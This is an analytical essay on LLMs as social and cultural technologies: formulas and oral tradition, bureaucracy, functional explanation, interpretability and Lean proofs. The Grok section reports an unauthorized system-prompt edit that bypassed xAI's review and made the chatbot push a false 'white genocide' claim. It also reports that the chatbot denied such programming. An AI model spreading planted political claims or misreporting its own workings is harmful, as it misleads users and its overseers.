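The contrast between LLMs and agents has held up worst. Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents act on a changing world, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals, and that more data and computing power will not turn LLMs into such agents. Developers have since connected LLMs to tools, so a model can run a program, read the error message and try something else. Most of the argument still holds, though, because an agent can also pass on culture, as a librarian does.

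### The people behind the text

According to Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) build on this example in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define a social technology as "a systematic means of reorganizing social relationships among human beings", and argue that LLMs fit this definition because they create relations between users and the people who wrote the training text. Users have the illusion that they are dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi think such illusions are common in modern life. For instance, a shopper comparing the prices of two shirts seldom thinks of the people who sewed them.

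They add, citing work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, that researchers can trace these relations by asking how an output's probability would change if one document had been missing from the training text. Suppose again that 600 of 1,000 refusal letters say the decision "will be disappointing", and that the model gives this ending a probability of 0.6. Without one of the 600 letters, the probability would be 599/999, or about 0.5996, so each official contributed about 0.0004. If the model instead writes "leaves you without a room for your mother", which only one official wrote, removing that official's letter would cut the probability from 0.001 to zero.

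Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers estimate the change with an influence function:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $f$ is the logarithm of the output's probability, $L(z)$ is the training penalty on document $z$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. $H$ describes how the total penalty curves as the parameters change. A document scores highly if adjusting the network to predict it better would also make the output more probable.

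Tracing therefore works best for unusual wording. For a stock phrase, it leads to hundreds of officials who each had almost no effect, and it is hard to argue that the claimant has a relationship with any of them. Tracing also requires access to both the model and its training text, which usually only the developer has.

The comparison with a market does not hold for payment. When the baker buys flour, some of the money reaches a farmer, but the official who wrote about the mother's room gets nothing when a model reuses the phrase, and never finds out. Farrell and colleagues do see a conflict of interest between writers, who want cheap distribution, and distributors, who want cheap writing. They say the owners of large models may be able to "skim the benefits of efficiency at the expense of others".

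In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi concentrate on LLMs and set aside scientific uses of AI, such as predicting how a protein folds from its chemical sequence. This is reasonable, since a biologist who uses such a program wants to know about a molecule, not about what people have written. But it makes the essay's title broader than its argument.

### Formulas and oral poetry

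Shalizi developed the cultural side of the theory in a talk at New York University in March 2026. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi 2026) starts from the claim that generative AI retrieves and combines information using formulas, meaning templates, genres, stereotypes and any other recurring pattern. He adds that much of human culture is formulaic too, "and that is OK". He concludes that, since formulas are traditions, generative AI is "mechanized/prosthetic tradition".

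Formulas in this sense include the commonplaces of rhetoric, but Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, is more interested in how they save effort. He points out that they help readers as well as writers. Scientific papers follow a rigid plan so that a reader can quickly find which chemicals the researchers used. Likewise, a claimant who has received official letters before will look for the appeal deadline near the end.

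Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who held that intelligence belongs to a person and dies with that person, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learnt it. Shalizi thinks LLMs give people access to intellect. In *CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2026) republished the slides of Shalizi's talk, one of which reads "Following a tradition means not having to think for oneself". DeLong adds that the hardest part of a problem is often choosing which earlier thinker to follow, and that LLMs are particularly good at this. If he is right, LLMs do some of what Barzun would have credited to intelligence.

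Shalizi's favourite comparison is with oral poetry, which Farrell works out in detail in *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*. In the 1930s the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia who could not read but could perform many long epics. The singers insisted that they repeated each song exactly, but Lord concluded that they put it together afresh each time. A singer began with a stock situation, such as a council at which warriors discuss going to battle, and filled it out with stock phrases that suited the metre. Homer's epics also use stock phrases, calling Achilles "godlike" in some lines and "swift-footed" in others, partly depending on how much of the line is left to fill. Once singers had a phrase that solved such a problem, they kept using it, which Lord called thrift.

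The benefit office's letter fits this description well. The refusal is the stock situation, "After carefully reviewing your circumstances" is one of its formulas, and the letter is not a copy of any original. Farrell sees a difference in the performance. A singer who notices the audience is restless can shorten the tale, and the listeners regard the song as his because he is there in front of them. Farrell says an LLM is a summary of the tales and can never be the singer. Chatbots do adjust to what a user types, so the difference has more to do with who is present than with whether the performance changes.

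*Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Recht, 2026) describes an experiment by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin that bears on both the formulas and the singer. The French writer Raymond Queneau told one dull story about a man on a bus in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin had AI write versions in the same styles, then asked 186 people and several LLMs which version captured a style better, Queneau's in English translation or the AI's.

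| How often the AI's version won | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| No authors named | 55% | 50% |
| Correct authors named | 48% | 30% |
| Authors swapped | 62% | 64% |

Without author names, the AI's versions did at least as well as Queneau's, as we would expect if a style is largely a set of formulas. Telling people that a human rather than an AI had written the AI's version raised its share by 14 points, and telling LLMs the same raised it by 34 points. So readers do care who they think wrote a text. Queneau's versions were at a disadvantage, however, because the translator had to carry his wordplay into English, while the AI could write for English readers from the start.

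Shalizi concludes more than his premises support. They may show that LLMs use traditional formulas, but he also says that LLMs are not problem-solving intelligence, and in 2025 he denied that they reason or plan at all. He says his argument does not depend on the details of the network, but whether anything inside the network plans does depend on them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts the line.

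Mathematics is an even harder case. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, notes that LLMs have begun to refute long-standing conjectures and to solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. Those answers were not in the accumulated knowledge that a model could retrieve. A defender of Shalizi could say that the model combined known techniques, as Farrell says programmers do when they fit a common formula to a particular problem. But human mathematicians also combine known techniques, so this reply makes it harder to say what intelligence adds to tradition.

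### Language models and bureaucracy

In January 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, but were still waiting for a computer to run it on. So Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students carried out the program by hand. Each person held a card with one step of the program or one piece of its memory, and together they proved theorems. Shalizi tells this story to show how hard it can be to distinguish an organisation from a machine that processes information. A benefit office works similarly, as one clerk checks identities, another checks incomes and a third writes letters.

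Farrell and Shalizi say that organisations and LLMs both produce coarse-grainings, a term from physics for descriptions that drop most details and keep the ones that matter for some purpose. An income limit, for example, reduces households to whether they earn more or less than a set amount. Farrell and Shalizi recommend asking what each coarse-graining leaves out and who gains from it.

Their best example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, as told by the historian William Cronon. Traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade required 90% sound grain. A farmer whose load was 89% sound got the price for the grade below. A grain elevator owner could then mix it with an equal load that was 91% sound and sell it all as top grade. Farmers felt that the elevator owners were stealing from them but found it hard to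 explain how, because the grades looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have the same difficulty with AI, perhaps a worse one, since a model may discard details that nobody has a name for.

In *The Poetics of Bureaucracy* (2026), Ben Recht, who studies machine learning, goes further and writes that "no computing technology is more bureaucratic than the large language model". He says that bureaucracy at its best lets someone in one part of an organisation make decisions without understanding every other part, but that it often hides who holds power. He reports the anthropologist Lily Chumley's argument that the chat box also hides who holds power. A caseworker types to the software as if to a colleague, while a contract she has never seen sets out what the office and the software company owe each other. Recht also reports Abbie Jacobs's point that somebody has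 to turn words such as "safe" and "fair" into measurements before a computer can apply them, and that people seldom discuss those choices.

In one respect, an LLM is less bureaucratic than the software it replaces. A bureaucracy is supposed to treat similar cases the same way, and a mail-merge template does. An LLM may give two caseworkers different answers about the same household because they phrased the question differently. Farrell and Shalizi note that officials with their own agendas could exploit this inconsistency.

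### Disagreements with Weatherby and the critics of power

Weatherby, who helped organise the workshop where Shalizi spoke, suggested that Shalizi was trying to revive structuralism. Shalizi wrote in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, that he was considering the suggestion. Their theories overlap. Farrell had already said in his review for Programmable Mutter that both describe LLMs as capturing the structures of written culture, such as genres, and making them usable in new ways.

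Gopnik and Weatherby differ over what makes culture valuable. According to Farrell's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), Gopnik's side values culture because it stores what people have found out by trying things in the world. On this view, LLMs learn only from that record, so they should be worse than children at discovering new causes and effects. In Weatherby's theory of signs, this lack of contact with the world reveals something about language and is hardly a defect. Gopnik would worry that nobody had checked the claimant's income before sending the refusal letter, while Weatherby would ask how the letter makes an income limit seem natural. Gopnik's view is easier to test, but its strength depends partly on how developers train a model, since one that learns from whether its code runs gets at least a little feedback from something other than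 text.

Farrell and colleagues disagree with the critics of power about whether to assume that AI centralises power. Alkhatib's definition makes centralisation part of what AI is. Farrell and colleagues treat concentrated ownership as one problem among several, and point out that people restrained earlier technologies by building institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. They add that this took long efforts by people inside and outside the industries concerned, which most critics of power would readily accept.

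Farrell argues that much depends on whom officials are supposed to answer to. His *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026) is about the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal bureaucracy. He says the project's supporters wanted officials to carry out the leader's programme, and hoped AI would do it more obediently. Other reformers want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. Some of the same tools might serve both aims. In the benefit office, a model could apply the minister's limit without exception, or it could find the rule about one-off payments and help the caseworker use it.

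Centralisation can also weaken the people at the top. Farrell and Shalizi observe that Chinese developers train LLMs to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. If officials rely on such models, they may fail to see problems that the regime would rather not discuss. In Maoist China, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

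### Whether the label is too broad

Every technology is social in the sense that people invent it, teach one another to use it and live differently afterwards. Calling LLMs a social technology explains nothing about them if it means only that. Farrell himself has said that the general claim is "still too broad to be particularly useful", and he divides it into more specific theories. One of these, about how people interpret what LLMs write, predicts that they will sometimes find a model's errors more believable than the truth, because a model's guess is what they would expect to hear and the truth may be surprising. A researcher could test this by showing people both.

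Shalizi answers the objection for cultural technologies. People pass on every technology, he says, but a specifically cultural one changes how they pass things on. This definition excludes the steam engine and includes the printing press.

The term "social technology" is harder to limit. Cyrus McCormick's moulding machines reorganised his relations with his workers quite systematically, so they seem to meet Farrell and Shalizi's definition, yet they have little in common with a market. Markets, elections and LLMs all work by summarising what large numbers of people know or want. Farrell and his co-authors rely on this feature throughout. Adding it to the definition would exclude both the moulding machines and the mail-merge template, which one official could have written alone.

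The writer William Cullerne Bown has objected that LLMs still differ from the other examples, because a market produces a single number and an election picks a winner, whereas an LLM can produce almost anything. Farrell replies in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that bureaucratic categories also serve many purposes. That is fair, but protein-folding programs are still a problem for this view. Developers train them on structures that thousands of scientists worked out in laboratories, so they too let people use information that others have accumulated. If that makes them social technologies, Farrell and Shalizi have left out part of their subject. If it doesn't, the phrase from the *Science* article can't explain what makes LLMs social.

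The label is more informative if it predicts how models will differ. Suppose a developer trained two copies of the same network, one on letters from offices that mention exceptions to the income limit and the other on letters from offices that never do. Farrell and his co-authors should expect the first copy to handle the one-off payment better, even though both copies have the same design. A steam engine's performance does not depend in this way on who wrote its manual.

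The literary scholar Ted Underwood proposes a larger version of this comparison in *A more interesting upside of AI*. He suggests training models on different genres, languages and historical periods, then comparing them to map how ways of thinking differ. A model trained only on Victorian poor-law correspondence, for example, might show which of the benefit office's assumptions are old and which are new. Underwood points out that writing was a cultural technology too, and that it eventually made the scientific paper and the novel possible, though he says the term sounds disappointing to people who were hoping for superintelligence.

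## Can a social function explain how a machine works?

Scholars who call LLMs a social technology and critics who say they centralise power both explain the machines by what they do for people. Sociologists have long argued about such explanations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a sociologist who says the purpose of monogamy is to preserve the family structure. If the sociologist means only that monogamy has this result, the claim doesn't explain why anyone practises it.

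An effect is anything that a thing brings about. Suppose the benefit office's LLM has shortened waiting times, reduced appeals and raised the electricity bill. These are all effects. A purpose is an effect that somebody wants, such as the shorter waiting times that the managers say they bought the LLM to achieve. A function, as the term is used here, is an effect that helps to explain something.

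*How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) distinguishes role functions, which explain how something works, from proper functions, which explain why it is there. A part's role function is what it contributes to a larger system. A thing has a proper function only if it is there because of what it does. A knife used to tighten a loose screw has that role for the moment, but nobody makes knives for tightening screws. Similarly, the LLM might have the role of discouraging appeals in the benefit office, even though LLMs exist for different reasons.

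Proper functions raise a puzzle, because a thing's effects come after it and so can't have produced it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa therefore require a history of selection or reinforcement, in which earlier examples of the thing had the effect and people made or kept more of them as a result. They cite Max Weber's claim that bureaucracy spread because it worked better than any other form of organisation. A state could, for example, have copied a neighbour's ministry because it was efficient.

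### Merton, Cohen and Elster

The sociologist Robert Merton thought his colleagues kept confusing people's motives with the results of what they did. *Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957) distinguishes two kinds of result that help a person or group to adapt: manifest functions, which people intended, and latent functions, which nobody intended or recognised. In one of his examples, the Hopi rain ceremony doesn't make rain, but it brings together the scattered members of a group and may strengthen their sense of belonging.

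Merton also describes the Hawthorne studies at Western Electric, where researchers spent about two and a half years changing the lighting to see how it affected output. Output rose both in the group whose lighting they changed and in the group whose lighting they left alone. The researchers asked only later how taking part in an experiment was affecting the workers and their relations with one another. An auditor who checks only whether the LLM has shortened waiting times could miss the fall in appeals in the same way.

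But finding a latent function is not enough to explain why a practice lasts. The Hopi may hold the ceremony because they believe it brings rain, and they might keep holding it even if it did nothing for the group.

G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history, tried to say what turns such a result into an explanation. He proposed "consequence laws". AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a reader's summary of a chapter by Cohen's critic Jon Elster, gives their form as "If (if A, then B), then A", or in symbols:

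$$(A \Rightarrow B) \Rightarrow A$$

Let A be "the office uses an LLM" and B be "fewer people appeal". The law, (A → B) → A, then means that any office where an LLM would reduce appeals will come to use one. The inner arrow has to mean "would bring about". If both arrows were the "if" of elementary logic, the formula would be equivalent to A, and we would learn only that the office uses an LLM.

Cohen thought people could defend such a law without knowing how the consequence has its influence. He argued that someone can correctly say giraffes developed long necks because long necks were useful for feeding, without saying how the usefulness led to the necks. This example comes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of seminar notes with the instructor's replies.

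A researcher following Cohen would compare many offices. Finding that 80 of 100 offices where an LLM would reduce appeals had bought one, compared with 30 of 100 where it would not, would support the law. Elster objects that a third factor could produce the same pattern. For example, offices that have closed their helplines to save money may be more likely to buy an LLM. The closures may also leave claimants who receive a discouraging letter with nobody to ask about it. An LLM would then reduce appeals at the offices that buy one, even though appeals had nothing to do with the purchase.

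Elster therefore insists on a mechanism. In his view, a latent function explains a practice only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The practice really has the effect.
2. The effect benefits some group.
3. The people who carry out the practice did not intend the effect.
4. The group that benefits does not recognise where the benefit comes from.
5. The effect sustains the practice, through feedback that passes through that group.

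The feedback is the hardest condition to meet. A cereal advertisement might cite a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school. The instructor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison points out that this is only a claim about what breakfast does. Explaining breakfast by its effect requires showing how good marks lead children to keep eating it. Elster accepts that competition between firms can provide this feedback, because firms with habits that raise profits tend to survive, whether or not any manager chose the habits for that reason. However, Jackson (2002) observes in *Functional Explanation in Economics* that clear cases of natural selection may be hard to find in human societies, so Elster's strict rule leaves little room for functional explanations.

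### Whether LLMs exist because they centralise power

The claim that LLMs exist because they centralise power might be about why companies continue to build larger ones, or why institutions keep them. It can't be about the first LLMs, which had no effect on anyone while researchers were still building them.

One possible feedback loop involves developers. A strong model brings a company customers, the company spends their money on computing power, and smaller rivals can't keep up with the model it trains next. But the money would pay for the next model even if the rivals were doing just as well. Revenue therefore sustains LLMs in this loop, but we can't tell whether dominance does too. A researcher could investigate this by comparing how much equally profitable companies invest in LLMs when some dominate their markets and others face strong competition.

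Another loop could work through the budgets of benefit offices without any manager noticing it. Suppose a ministry gives each of 100 offices a fixed sum, and all of them try the same LLM for a year. Appeals fall in 60 offices and stay level in 40. An office that loses fewer appeals pays out less, so it has money left to renew the licence. If 54 of the 60 renew but only 12 of the 40 can afford to, the offices where appeals fell rise from 60% to 82% of the LLM's users. If three-quarters of each group renew, the share stays at 60%, and the effect on appeals has not helped keep LLMs in use.

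A rise to 82% would still need checking. Appeals may have fallen because the LLM helped caseworkers make fewer mistakes, in which case claimants have lost no power. Someone would have to re-decide a sample of the refusals to find out whether people with good cases had given up.

A simpler explanation for several of the critics' examples is that somebody wanted the result. McCormick installed his moulding machines to break a union, and Torres thinks the founders of the leading AI companies set out to build superintelligence. Elster calls such explanations intentional and distinguishes them from functional ones because they depend on the effects people expect, whether or not those effects occur. If the managers bought the LLM to reduce appeals, that intention explains the purchase even if appeals then rise. The explanation doesn't require a feedback loop, and the evidence for it would be in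 meeting minutes, emails and contracts.

Jackson describes an intermediate case, in which people notice an unplanned benefit and keep the arrangement because of it. This may be the most realistic account of the benefit office. The managers buy the LLM to shorten waiting times, see that fewer people are appealing, and renew the contract partly for that reason.

Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, also criticised Marxist writers for assuming that every institution in a capitalist society persists because it serves capitalism. When a state acted against capitalists' short-term interests, these writers said it was protecting their long-term ones. Elster called this "heads I win, tails you lose". A critic of AI could argue the same way when a company gives up some control by releasing an open-weight model, and say that the company is making other developers dependent on it. That might be true,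 but only someone who plans ahead can accept a loss now for a gain later, so the critic would need evidence that the company had such a strategy.

Even if a researcher found the budget loop, it would explain only why offices have something that reduces appeals. A longer form or a closed helpline might reduce them just as well, which Jackson mentions as a standard difficulty with functional explanation. The function doesn't explain why the offices use an LLM in particular, or how the LLM composes a letter.

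Training is the one place where an effect on people clearly shapes the machine. When raters prefer letters with a sentence of sympathy, post-training strengthens whatever parts of the network made that sentence more probable. Those parts are there because of their effect on raters, although no engineer designed them and no rater knows they exist. This meets the demand for a history of reinforcement better than most examples from sociology. But training reinforces whatever earns a high rating, and pleasing raters centralises power only if their preferences favour institutions over claimants. Someone would have to show that they do.

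### The purpose of a system is what it does

Stafford Beer's slogan seems to offer a way round all these conditions. Beer, a management consultant and cyberneticist, used it in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts slowly between repair shops. The company might have seen this as a system for keeping little money tied up in parts, but Beer, who needed a part for his car, saw it as a system for not supplying them. He accepted that observers attribute purposes to systems. On that understanding, a tenants' adviser can say that the LLM's purpose is to reduce appeals and a manager can say that it is to shorten waiting times, but neither has explained why the office owns it.

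The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in 2025. If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. In fact, the hospital tries to cure as many people as it can but falls short because cancer is hard to treat, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect. Alexander searched for the slogan on X and found that people who applied it to an example almost always claimed that a result they disliked must be deliberate.

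Alexander makes a better argument in his follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. He says that a good theory of a system's purpose should predict what its members will do. For example, hospital managers would adopt a cheap policy that cured more patients, and they would fire anyone who suggested getting a doctor to start drinking again to keep the cure rate at 66%.

One of his readers, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed a similar test, which asks whether the system would happily switch if it could get the good result without the bad one. The tenants' charity could offer the benefit office a new letter that takes no longer to send but mentions the exception for one-off payments. If the managers refuse it and can give no other reason, they probably want to keep appeals low. Alexander likes the test but worries that an organisation may have no single answer, since the caseworkers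 might welcome the new letter while the finance director blocks it.

Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes*, replies that people have goals and systems have purposes. Reddy agrees that the slogan misleads when a system faces a hard problem, as a hospital does, but finds it useful when different incentives would have led to a different result. A civil service that rewards caution will move slowly whatever its leaders hope for, which is a good reason to study incentives. However, Reddy also describes a purpose as "the implicit justification for the system's continued existence", which brings back the question of why the system lasts. Reddy's example of a bird's wing works because natural selection connects what wings do with why birds have them, but somebody would still have to find such a connection for a benefit office.

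The quarrel is partly about words. On a personal notebook site, nelhage (2025) notes that some people use the slogan to mean "study what the system actually does", while others use it to infer that the operators secretly intend some persistent harm. The advice to study behaviour is close to a truism, but very useful to an engineer looking for a fault. The inference about hidden intent is sometimes right but needs other evidence. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are exactly what somebody designed it to produce.

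Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa suggest a more demanding test for goals in behaviour. A goal-directed system returns to its course after a disturbance and can reach the same end by different means, whether or not anyone in it intends that end. Suppose a court orders the office to mention the exception in every letter, and appeals rise. If they stay high, nothing in the office was keeping them low. If the office soon shortens the deadline and appeals fall again, and something similar happens after the next ruling, it is reasonable to say that the office is organised to keep appeals low.

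### Handguns and stun guns

Alkhatib's comparison of handguns with stun guns works for only some questions. A person facing a robber with either weapon has good reason to hand over her wallet, and a law against armed robbery can cover both. But if she is thinking of running away, it matters that a stun gun works only at close range and a bullet can cross a street. A surgeon treats a bullet wound differently from an electric shock. Police forces issue stun guns because people usually survive the shock, which depends on how the weapon works.

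The mechanism drops out when it can affect the answer only through something we already know. Let $M$ be the mechanism that produced a letter, $L$ the letter itself, and $Y$ whether the claimant appeals. If the claimant sees nothing except the letter, then

$$P(Y \mid L, M) = P(Y \mid L)$$

This is why replacing the LLM with a mail-merge template that produced the same sentences would not change her decision. The equation would fail if a note on the envelope told her that AI had written the letter and this made her less willing to challenge it. Alkhatib's definition is most useful when the equation holds, because his main concern is what happens to the person who receives the decision.

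The mechanism matters much more to someone who wants to predict future letters. Suppose the office decides to tell people about the exception for one-off payments. With a template, a programmer adds a sentence and every letter then contains it. With an LLM, a manager might add the rule to its standing instructions, and the model could then mention the exception to the right households, to all of them, or hardly ever. Describing both machines as weapons doesn't help predict which will happen. Anyone who wants to know has to test the model or look inside it.

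### Marr's levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that a machine that processes information needs to be explained at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents things. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies these levels to neural networks.

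The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 shows how the levels differ. At the computational level, the model is adding. At the algorithmic level, it combines a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit. At the implementation level, chips multiply large tables of numbers. A pupil who carries the 1 solves the same problem with a different algorithm and a brain instead of chips.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly says that calling an LLM a pattern-matcher describes only its training task, much as "gravity acting on water" is true of a river but does not explain its course. Kelly also finds circuit-based accounts too narrow, because a complete list of parts is not a theory of an engine. That is a fair description of the field at present, though partial knowledge of the parts can still be enough for many repairs.

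Marr's computational level explains why a calculation suits a task. An LLM's social function doesn't belong at that level, though both seem to be about what the machine is for. Marr's own example was a cash register, which adds prices because a customer who buys two things owes the sum of their prices. The register may also help the shop's owner catch dishonest assistants, which might explain why the owner bought it, but the arithmetic would be the same in a shop where everyone was honest.

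Social accounts usually describe a system larger than the LLM. One could apply Marr's levels to the benefit office. Its task is to decide who receives support, its procedure sends each claim from a caseworker to the LLM and back, and people and computers carry the procedure out. Here the LLM is a part with a role function. An interpretability researcher instead treats the LLM as the whole system and looks for the role functions of its features. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa say that researchers choose the containing system according to what interests them, so either choice is acceptable.

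The accounts can still conflict when both claim to explain the same fact. Suppose a critic says the refusal letter mentions a careful review because the office told the model to sound fair, and a researcher says the phrase comes from the training text. They can remove any instruction about tone from the prompt and run the model again. If the phrase still appears, the instruction was not necessary to produce it.

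### Grok's remarks on "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In one conversation, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, a Baltimore Orioles player.

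xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. It dated the edit to about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and said that the new text directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that, by xAI's account, the edit had bypassed its normal review, and that the company promised further checks. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, and that Grok's system prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

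Every token of a reply depends on both the system prompt and the user's message, so a new sentence in the prompt could alter an answer about baseball as well as one about South Africa. But developers train models to ignore instructions that don't apply. A shop's chatbot, for example, can have a rule about refunds and still not mention them when somebody asks for the opening hours. So next-token prediction explains how the edit could affect the baseball answer, but not why it did.

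In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said of a later incident that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are "still just doing the statistical trick of predicting the next word." Kelly's complaint about pattern-matching applies here too, because Grok was also predicting the next word on 13 May, when it presumably answered questions about baseball normally.

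xAI's engineers could have given a better explanation. They could run the baseball question many times with the old prompt and many times with the new one, and then try narrower versions of the new instruction. If a version limited to questions about South Africa left the baseball answers alone, the trouble was that somebody had worded the instruction too broadly. If the topic still came up, the model was bad at confining an instruction to its subject, and an attribution graph might help to show why.

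Even the most detailed graph would begin with the system prompt, because the prompt is an input to the network. The network contains no record of who typed the new instruction or how that person avoided review. Asking Grok would not reveal this either. According to eWeek, CNBC reported that the chatbot denied having any programming to promote ideas such as "white genocide". xAI may already have reversed the edit by then, but a denial would be weak evidence in any case, because language models can misreport their own workings. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could not report correctly how it had added two numbers.

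xAI held the relevant records and published little from them. Gizmodo called it "a real mystery" who had tinkered with Grok, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What xAI disclosed in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Why did a baseball question lead to South Africa? | Repeated runs with the old and new prompts | A description of the new instruction |
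| Who made the change? | Editing logs | The time, but no name |
| Why could they make it? | Staff permissions and review rules | That the change had bypassed review |
| Who answered for it? | Personnel decisions | Promises of new checks |

A social account can start from the gaps in this table. One company controls a chatbot that answers people across a large social network, and its safeguards didn't stop somebody from changing those answers in the middle of the night. 404 Media concluded that LLMs are "reflections of the people who program them." A critic might add that Musk grew up in South Africa and that the owner of a chatbot has an obvious opportunity to spread his views. None of this shows who made the edit or whether Musk knew about it.

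It also fails to explain the baseball answer. Whoever wrote the instruction probably misjudged its effect, since anyone who wanted to persuade people that a white genocide was happening had good reason to confine the subject to conversations about South Africa, where the instruction would have attracted less attention. Dash's assumption implies that somebody designed the system to bring up genocide in conversations about baseball. Explaining the mistake requires knowing how the model responds to instructions.

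This affects what would prevent a repeat. Stricter review makes it harder for one employee to act alone, and publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice a change. But in July, after another change to its instructions, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had to remove a directive. A reviewer who finds a new sentence harmless still doesn't know how the model will respond to it until someone tests it.

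### When an explanation reassures

Explanations can also help an institution look trustworthy. xAI's statement gave the time of the edit almost to the minute, which made the company seem in control of events, but it left out who was responsible. Interpretability could be used in the same way. The benefit office might send the claimant a diagram in which a feature for "income above the limit" leads to the word "unable". The diagram might be accurate, and it might persuade her that the decision was fair. But it would explain only how the model worded a refusal that a caseworker had already chosen, and it would contain nothing about one-off payments. If offices did this often, critics of power could reasonably call interpretability a form of legitimation, meaning that it makes power seem rightful to the people subject to it.

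Ayonrinde and Jaburi provide part of a reply. They want explanations that are more than "just-so stories" and that evidence could prove wrong, so they set a standard for the steps between input and output. If an explanation predicts activity $s_i$ at layer $i$ of the network, and the actual activity there is $x_i$, the explanation is faithful to the extent that

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at each layer } i$$

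for the kind of input it is supposed to cover. Producing the right output is not enough. Carrying the 1 gives the right answer to 36 + 59, for example, but fails this test as an account of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks explanations of a network are only comforting stories, because a researcher can check an explanation's steps and reject it if they are wrong. It helps less when the explanation is accurate but explains the wrong thing. The benefit office's diagram could meet the standard at every layer and still distract the claimant from the rule that should have decided her case. She also can't check the diagram, because she has no access to the network. Her adviser would learn more from a copy of the prompt, which would show that the caseworker had typed "refuse".

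## Can rhetoric account for proofs, working code and other checked results?

Weatherby thinks rhetoric plays a larger part than deduction when LLMs reason, so checked results are the hardest thing for his account to explain. A refusal letter succeeds if its reader accepts it, but much of what LLMs now write has to pass tests that a show of sympathy or expertise can't affect. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, and a test suite runs code to see whether it gives the expected results.

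### The refusal letter as a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Here is the refusal letter's argument in Lean:

```lean
-- The household is plainly over the limit, so it cannot have an award.
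theorem refusal (income limit : Nat) (award : Prop)
    (over : income > limit) : ¬ award :=
  over
```

The first line is a comment, which Lean ignores. The next two lines state the theorem. `income` and `limit` are whole numbers, `award` is a claim that may be true or false, and `over` is a proof that the income is above the limit. The conclusion, `¬ award`, means there is no award. The last line gives `over` as the proof. Lean rejects it with a type mismatch, because a proof that the income is above the limit is not a proof that there is no award.

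A claimant who reads the letter fills in the missing premise herself. Lean fills in nothing, so the office has to write down that nobody above the limit can qualify:

```lean
theorem refusal (income limit : Nat) (award : Prop)
    (rule : income > limit → ¬ award)
    (over : income > limit) : ¬ award :=
  rule over
```

Lean accepts this version, and no rewording of the comment would have made it accept the first one. But the accepted proof still gives the wrong result for this claimant, because the real rules make an exception for one-off payments. Lean has checked that the refusal follows from the rule as written, but someone still has to check that the office wrote the rule correctly.

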